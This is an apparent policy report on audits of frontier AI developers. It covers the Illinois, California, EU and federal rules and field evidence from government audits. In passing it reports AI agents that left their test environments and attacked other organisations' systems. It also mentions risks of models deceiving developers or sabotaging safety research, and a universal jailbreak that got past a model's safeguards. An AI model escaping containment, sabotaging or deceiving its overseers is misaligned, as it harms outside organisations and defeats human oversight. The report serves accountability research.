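# Mandated and Locally Owned Audits of Frontier AI Developers: What Makes Them Work

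## What is an audit of an AI developer, and who can order or own one?

An audit is a structured examination of an organisation's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that other people can use. Accountants audit company books, and safety inspectors audit food plants and aircraft makers. Frontier AI developers are a newer kind of auditee (the organisation under audit). They build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. So far, outsiders have mostly examined these companies by invitation, on terms the company negotiated, but governments have begun to require audits. On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which goes further than the laws of California and New York, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note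 in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The case for audits starts from the difficulty of knowing whether AI developers follow their published safety frameworks. These documents set out how a developer will detect and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Twelve companies had one in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The paper also points out that hardly anyone apart from the staff who carry out a framework can tell whether the company follows it. Customers and governments cannot tell, and quite often the company's own board cannot either.

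### Auditing a company and testing a model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose abilities are no more than a year behind the best. It counts companies that train or significantly extend such systems as frontier developers, but not firms that only build products on someone else's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead uses the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure. Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one that also had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that trained an excellent model with less computing could therefore meet the paper's definition but not the Act's.

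Brundage and colleagues also distinguish two activities within an audit, verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. They use "evaluation" broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The term more commonly refers only to tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit may include such tests, but their results alone do not amount to an audit of the company.

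A release from February 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three evaluations of a new coding model's ability to attack computer systems. One gave it puzzles that involved breaking into deliberately vulnerable software, another had it exploit real security holes in web applications, and the third had it carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "High" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and decided to treat it as High. Anyone with the model and the test sets could repeat these evaluations without interviewing any employees.

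Whether OpenAI then did what its own framework requires after that result is a question about the company. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project said it had not. The group argued that a High rating triggers safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", but a policy lawyer at the advocacy group Encode said it did not look ambiguous at all.

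A benchmark score can't settle this, so an auditor would have to read the framework as it stood on release day, decide which reading holds, and examine the records behind the judgement that the model lacked autonomy. That judgement was uncertain, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The company also wrote that its after-the-fact monitoring of the model's use inside OpenAI would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. The audit's conclusion would therefore depend almost entirely on how the auditor reads one clause, and that clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, so an auditor would need to establish which version applies before starting.

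Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way staff apply it are good enough to contain the risk. A company with an undemanding framework can pass a compliance review every year. Developers themselves tend to use terms that focus more on the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's joint body, covers outsiders who confirm a developer's tests, try different ones or lend scarce expertise, and expressly excludes broader auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. Brundage and colleagues think that scope is too narrow, because weak security or bad internal decisions can cause harm even when a model is never released.

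### Six decisions

An audit can be independent of the company in some respects and not in others, because control over it splits into at least six decisions that different parties can make: who starts the audit, who picks and pays the auditor, who sets the criteria, who grants access, who decides what the public may read, and who must act on the findings. Developers currently make most of these decisions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the companies largely determine what assessors examine, who does the testing, who pays, what is made public, and even how people interpret the results.

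Whoever can start an audit can also choose when it happens and stop it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths they think will be most informative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot with several developers in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any of them could have left silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its non-public information. A law that fixes a yearly date, as in Illinois, removes that freedom.

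Whoever chooses the auditor usually also pays for the audit, but the two roles can be separated. The Illinois legislators left both to the developer, but reduced the risk by barring the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and by banning fees that depend on the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar minimum standards for outside assessors who work inside a developer: full editorial control, open handling of conflicts of interest, and no payment that depends on the outcome.

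The choice of criteria may matter more than the choice of auditor, though it gets less attention. Illinois law lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased models, but the developer writes the content. The auditor then checks the developer against that framework, which the developer can revise as long as it publishes the changed version with a justification within 30 days.

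Lack of access is usually the main obstacle for an uninvited auditor. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts, and researchers who probe without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Most outsiders get only black-box access, meaning they see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. A statute can take some of this control away from the developer. The Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may be required to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

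Companies can also limit what an auditor publishes. Some of METR's earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The 2026 pilot was less restrictive, but participants could still redact non-public information, and METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. An auditor can also check a company's redactions. When Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might covertly sabotage its work, METR (2025) reviewed the unpublished evidence and found the redactions justified on balance. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let embedded evaluators work inside their companies, and Kalkar and colleagues report that publication is already a point of friction.

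The last decision is what happens to the findings. Even a compulsory audit by an auditor who is fully independent on the other five counts can still produce findings that nobody has to act on. Illinois requires the auditor to describe any material deviations and recommend any improvements, but the audit provision sets no deadline for the developer to adopt them. Homewood and colleagues describe three options for a company that falls short in a voluntary review. In their minimal version, the company delays nothing. It could instead delay some development or release until it complies in key areas, or delay until it complies everywhere.

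### Mandated and owned are two scales

An externally mandated audit is one that a law, regulator, court or other outside body requires, whether or not the auditee wants it. A locally owned audit is one whose purpose, criteria or follow-up the auditee's own people helped set and accept as theirs. A mandate mostly concerns how an audit starts and the duty to respond to it, while ownership concerns what the audit is for and whether staff believe in it. An audit can therefore have a strong mandate and strong local ownership, or little of either.

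Some audits fall between voluntary and legally required. California passed a law in September 2026 that officially recognises qualified verification organisations but doesn't require developers to use one. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed by 2025 to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that includes such a commitment in its framework may be legally required to keep it.

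| | Auditee's people own it, at least in part | Auditee's people do not own it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandated** | The yearly audits that the Illinois General Assembly has ordered from 2028, against a framework the developer writes | The compliance audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which Homewood and colleagues cite as a legal mandate |
| **Not mandated** | The review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 | The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan reported |

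None of the four cases fits its corner exactly. The Illinois audits have not begun, and a framework that a company's lawyers wrote to satisfy a statute is weak evidence that its engineers accept it. European platforms must meet obligations that legislators wrote, so their audits belong on the right-hand side. Anthropic wrote the Opus 4.6 report and gave METR an unredacted copy along with other materials, so its ownership is about as strong as it can be. In the oddest case, the Midas Project measured OpenAI against OpenAI's own framework, but nobody at OpenAI chose the purpose of the exercise or accepts the conclusion. The group also had no privileged access, so its review was much more limited than a full audit.

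A developer can control an audit without its staff feeling that they own it. Its legal department may fight over every redaction while its safety team still sees the audit as someone else's job.

### Four things an audit might achieve

Saying that an audit "works" could mean that the auditee now complies with a rule, or that its staff have changed what they do. It could also mean that outcomes have improved, with fewer stolen models or fewer people harmed. Or it could mean that outsiders have justified confidence in the company, trusting it about as much as the evidence warrants. Brundage and colleagues treat safer practice and outsiders' confidence as separate motives for auditing that often but not always require the same audit design.

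A developer can improve its compliance with its own framework by changing the wording, without changing its practices. OpenAI said it would make its narrower reading of the disputed clause explicit in later versions of the framework. An auditor who checked the same conduct against the new wording might find full compliance even if the safeguards had not changed.

A developer can also change its practices without much effect on outcomes. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about ten hours developing a universal jailbreak, a message that gets a model past its safeguards on many forbidden requests at once. Given up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a test set that OpenAI supplied. A developer can change its safeguards to block a jailbreak like this, but attackers may soon find another, and OpenAI lists undiscovered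 universal jailbreaks among the remaining risks.

Outcomes are also the hardest of the four to measure, because the harms that matter most are rare. The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. If the chance of such an incident were 2% a year and audits halved it, the probability of a decade with no incident would be 82% without audits and 90% with them. Ten years with no incident would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the audits helped.

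An audit can leave outsiders with too much confidence in a developer or too little. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review may create a false sense of security. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, since much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Confidence can be too low when a developer fixes a serious fault after a confidential review, because outsiders never hear of the fix and have no more reason to trust the company than before. Brundage and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance so that readers know how much checking supports a conclusion.

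### Why volunteers make a poor comparison

Comparing developers that invite auditors with developers that an outside body compels to accept them may not show which kind of audit works, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose five careful companies have two safety incidents a year each, and five careless ones have six each. The careful companies invite auditors because they expect to look good, while a regulator sends compulsory auditors to the careless ones. Even if neither kind of audit had any effect, a researcher comparing the groups would find three times as many incidents under compulsory audits, and would probably conclude that invited audits reduce incidents and compulsory ones increase them.

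Researchers call this a selection effect. It can also be reversed, when a company in trouble asks for a review to repair its reputation. The conditions for a selection effect clearly exist among AI developers, because participation in outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few companies when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it at the end of 2025. METR's pilot also gave companies the right to leave silently, which could have added to the effect because readers would have seen only the companies that stayed.

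The cleanest remedy is random assignment, in which researchers use a lottery to choose which eligible organisations get an audit. The audited and unaudited groups then have roughly the same mix of careful and careless organisations, and they should also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily explain, the audit is the likely cause. Researchers can also randomise a single decision about the audit, for instance by auditing every organisation and randomly assigning only who pays.

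Chance differences between randomly assigned groups shrink as the groups get larger, but there are few frontier developers. If twelve companies, six careful and six careless, are divided at random into two groups of six, one group ends up with at least four of the careful ones in 524 of the 924 possible draws. A company's claims could still be selected at random for an auditor to check, but that would measure the effect on individual claims and reveal little about the company as a whole.

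When researchers can't assign audits by lottery, they look for a natural experiment, an event or rule that sorted organisations for reasons unrelated to how well they behave. A legal threshold can do this. A developer with $490 million in revenue is probably much like one with $510 million, but Illinois will require only the larger one to hire an auditor. Staggered start dates can also work. If one region starts audits two years before another, researchers can compare how much each changed over those years, which removes the effect of trends common to both. Both methods rest on assumptions that can fail, since companies might arrange their revenue to stay below the threshold, and the two regions might already have been changing at different rates.

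The effects of auditing frontier developers are also hard to measure. Few developers are near any threshold, and a company audited in Illinois is the same company in every other state, so there may be no unaffected group to compare it with. Most of the measured evidence on audits comes from hospitals, factories and public works, which number in the hundreds or thousands.

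## Which audits does the law require of frontier developers?

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, and the requirement does not take effect until 2028, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. New York and the European Union rely mostly on developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. Congress is considering a bill but has not passed it, and the independent assessments that the largest developers promised the White House in September 2026 are voluntary.

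### Illinois

The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to follow a published framework and to hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028. A company that first crosses the law's size thresholds after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

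The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers more than the framework. It also requires a large developer to publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer must send the state's emergency agency summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. It also may not make materially false statements about its risks or its compliance. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section, so the auditor does not have to check either. This is a strange gap, since an unreported incident is one of the things an outsider would most want an auditor to find. However, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so a determined auditor could still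 ask about them.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named senior people to implement the rules and given them the power to do so. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so in Homewood and colleagues' terms, Illinois requires a compliance review rather than an adequacy review.

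The Act sets few requirements for auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no such expert on staff could therefore qualify by hiring one as a contractor. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, point out that the Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial interest, but the Illinois General Assembly's text of the Act supports their claim.

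Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the state's Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their version on the same grounds. A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have let California's Attorney General see the unredacted audit report on request, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

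In Illinois, a bad audit finding has no automatic consequence, but a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the Act. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The auditor's report could therefore become evidence against the company that paid for it, which gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation by a developer that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. The same maximum applies to a developer that skips the audit, so a company that expected a very damaging report might find it cheaper to have none, if it could bear the publicity.

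A federal law could eventually replace parts of this arrangement. The Act lets developers comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if that federal standard requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. No federal rule currently requires such audits.

### California

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that policymakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early, and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies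 some power to check. It doesn't require developers to undergo outside audits.

Two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate the auditors instead. SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria, which cover technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. That company may pay the organisation market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The statute expressly does not require any developer to hire such an organisation (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations must report to the state each year on their own methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at developers.

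The main incentive to volunteer is legal protection, and legislators weakened it as the bill progressed. In an early version, a developer sued over harm could use its model's certificate as a defence. A later version offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could rebut. Under the final text, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A legal briefing on Mondaq calls that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit might also hurt the developer, because a plaintiff who learns of it has a reason to demand the report.

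The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of AI controls for compliance with state law must be registered. According to Mondaq, each audit report must include remedies for any deficiencies, the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject matter at the audited company. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because they already have a regulator.

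The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit also became weaker. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier drafts barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the developer soon after signing a favourable report.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. The order followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order moved the deadline for the SB 813 criteria to May 1, 2027 and the main work on the register to December 1, 2027. It also gave state agencies until November 16, 2026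 to recommend whether the law should require verification organisations to work on site at developers, and whether these organisations should check the safety documents developers file. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* also lists among the proposals a "kill switch" that an outside body would test regularly. The order does not impose any of these proposals on developers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the ideas were in the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

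The recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than the existing laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The panel of four experts also proposed that California license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence. It suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers would no longer choose their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the part of his statement that CalMatters quotes does not mention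 audits.

### New York and the European Union

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators have since amended. Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), groups it with SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act as laws under which developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Developers usually produce risk assessments, governance frameworks, incident reports and a report on each model. They can meet these obligations without having an outside auditor check the documents. New York City does require audits of some hiring software, but those audits check for bias and don't cover frontier models.

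The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than Illinois can. The Act does not require developers to hire an auditor, but the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

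The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. It may also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. These evaluations cover the model and are not audits of the company. The developer reports on them to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

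### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the federal proposal for compulsory audits, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in the House of Representatives. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (September 2026), the bill would require an independent organisation to determine whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This adequacy review would be much harder than the Illinois audit because the auditor would have to judge how much risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed answer.

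The bill would also require developers to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. California and Illinois have already enacted similar requirements, so the main change would be having outsiders judge a developer's protocols.

Developers have meanwhile promised four layers of safeguards in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers. First, a company runs controls on its models during training and use. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Fourth, a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company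 fixes any problems.

The accord leaves almost every decision about the audit to the companies. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the signatories will work out standards together (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also creates no legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

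### Support and objections

Several companies that would face audits have backed them. The Malackowskis note that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois Act. OpenAI also supports the audit clause of the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill, and CBS News calls this the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. This is probably better evidence that OpenAI is willing to be audited than its support for the Illinois Act, since the federal clause would have an outsider judge whether its safety protocols were good enough. Anthropic was more guarded about California's November recommendations. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said they advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but he did not endorse any particular rule.

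Some critics consider the voluntary commitments far too weak. *Incumbent Advantage*, published in the newsletter AI Central, points out that the accord has no deadlines, enforcement or penalties, and argues that its signatories had publicly called for more than they signed. Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government makes them.

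AI Central also raises the opposite concern about future laws. If Congress wrote the accord's four layers into law, the signatories would already have the staff and committees to comply, while smaller rivals would have to add them. The newsletter reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the big developers' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors. This objection is fair against a law that covers every developer, but much weaker against the Illinois Act, which requires a framework and an audit only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but those duties cost less. The objection might still matter for a company just above the threshold, which would spend a larger share of its revenue on an audit than Google would.

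The California Chamber of Commerce had a different objection. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" at a legislative hearing, according to Citizen Portal. She said that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and that a register without them would create distrust. Legislators partly addressed this concern by delaying the register from 2027 to 2029 and pairing it with SB 813, which requires the state to develop criteria. Newsom's order then shortened the delay by more than a year.

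### Who could do the work?

Bennett's complaint about standards still holds. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves. The Illinois Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants developed those for other purposes, and they include no method for testing whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

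The Malackowskis see two main groups of candidates, each with half of the necessary skills. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written set of controls, but have yet to combine this with expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluation labs understand the models but mostly test them, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The Illinois Act forbids an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, but it does not define the term and allows the developer to pay the auditor. The Malackowskis overstate the Act when they say it also forbids research relationships. An auditor who owned the developer's shares would presumably be ineligible, but one who had published a joint paper with its staff probably would not be.

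The main difficulty is finding auditors who are both qualified and independent. Only a handful of companies are likely to exceed both Illinois thresholds, so a few good teams could cover them all, but each team would need very broad expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody on it can examine the missing role. People with these skills also move between oversight and industry. Cuéllar helped write *Trust but Verify* before joining Anthropic, and one of that report's advisers has since gone to OpenAI. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the best-qualified auditors, while loose ones would admit people with a reason to go easy on the developer.

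Even auditors with no financial stake may want to stay on good terms with developers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep the labs willing to work with them. Having more auditors might ease this pressure, since a developer could not threaten the whole field by dropping one of them. But it could also make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

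States have begun to build such a profession, though perhaps too slowly for Illinois's audit duty. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a Virginia law that directs a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The deadline for California's register is only a month before the Illinois duty starts, and Illinois does not require its auditors to be on any register. Unless legislatures pass new mandates that start quickly, 2027 will more likely be a year of preparation than "the year of the AI audit" that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicted in MLex (2026).

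### The rules in December 2026

| Regime | Who it covers | What an outsider checks | Who may do it | What the public sees | After a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Compliance with one section of the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest | Summary and redacted report | Attorney General may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
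| California: SB 53, SB 813, AB 1405 | Large developers; AI auditors | Nothing compulsory | Registered auditors from 2029; official status optional | The developer's framework | No special penalty; an audit may count in a lawsuit | Register due December 2027 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Nothing compulsory | No rule | The developer's disclosures | No audit finding to act on | No audit duty |
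| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | The model, if the developer signed the Code and no exception applies | Qualified independent evaluators | At most a summary | Commission can fine for breaches of the Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether the company's controls work | Any independent auditor or evaluator | No agreed format | Board committee oversees fixes | Signed September 2026; no deadline |
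| FRONTIER Act, as of September 2026 | The largest developers | Whether safety protocols are rigorous enough | An independent organisation | Developers' reports on their models | Not law | Not law |

No one has carried out a statutory audit of a frontier developer's safety practices. The EU's Digital Services Act has required audits at some companies that also build frontier models, but those audits cover their online platforms. American authorities have started to use other powers. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024, it would have required developers to hire auditors starting in 2026, two years before Illinois will.

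## Do audits imposed from outside change organisations?

Compulsory audits usually change organisations, but the changes tend to be modest and focused on what the auditors check. In the best studies, the threat of an audit reduced unexplained losses from village road projects by about 30%, past audits reduced corruption in Brazilian municipalities by about 8%, and safety inspections reduced workplace injuries by 4% to 9%. Doubling the rate of pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, had little effect. Hospital inspections have led staff to follow some standards more closely, but researchers have not been able to show that inspections reduce patient deaths. None of these studies involved AI developers.

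### Theft from public funds

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically around $8,800. In each village an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The government's audit agency normally visited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. A lottery selected these villages by whole subdistrict, because officials in an unaudited village might otherwise have worried that auditors working next door would visit them too.

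Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team used this information to estimate what the road had cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing expenditure. Some material is lost from any road without theft, for instance when sand blows off a truck, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much to allow for.

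In villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where officials expected an audit. If the audits had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. With the culverts and retaining walls included, the gap was 9.1 percentage points and the corresponding probability was about 3%. When the analysis compared only villages in the same district group, the fall for the roads alone was 4.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The audits very probably reduced theft, but the size of the reduction is less certain. Olken estimates it at about eight points.

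Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already received auditors during construction did no better than those still waiting for them. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or purchases without proper tenders. This was rarely enough to prosecute anyone, which may explain why about a fifth of the money still went missing. The audits seemed to work best where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing.

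Officials may also have partly replaced theft with favouritism. The auditors did not check who got jobs on the road, and in villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it. That is a large difference, since only 30% of all households had anyone working on the project. Olken thinks this substitution happened, and finds some evidence against the alternative explanation that relatives were more reliable workers.

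A separate lottery tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms to the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but the estimated reductions in missing expenditure were only 1.5 to 3 percentage points for both measures, not distinguishable from zero. Invitations alone cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials, a much larger share of the cost, hardly changed. Olken suggests that workers came to defend their own pay, and that nobody had a similar personal stake in the materials.

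The villagers were the road's intended users, not the officials under scrutiny, so this did not test a locally owned audit. But it may reveal a drawback of mandates. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that participation substantially reduced missing expenditure in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring a project when they expect a credible auditor to do it.

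Brazil offers a larger and longer test. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. Their reports went online and to prosecutors, the police and the courts. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities audited in the same lotteries, some of which had also been audited before, because corruption could be observed only where auditors had looked for it. Those with an earlier audit had about 8% fewer corrupt acts, a statistically significant difference. Mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored medical supplies, was only about 2% lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

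The true effect on corruption may be larger, because the comparison municipalities could learn from audits of their neighbours. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station, and had no detectable effect in places without local media. They also tested whether mayors had become better at hiding theft, which would make them appear more honest in these data, and found no sign of it.

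An audit raised the likelihood of a later police crackdown or corruption conviction by about 20%. A convicted mayor could not run for office for at least five years. Using a mathematical model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risks, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to the legal penalties mayors expected. Voters removing corrupt mayors, and mayors' concern about re-election, mattered much less. The share depends on the model's assumptions, but the importance of penalties fits the Indonesian results.

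### Injuries, pollution and where inspectors go

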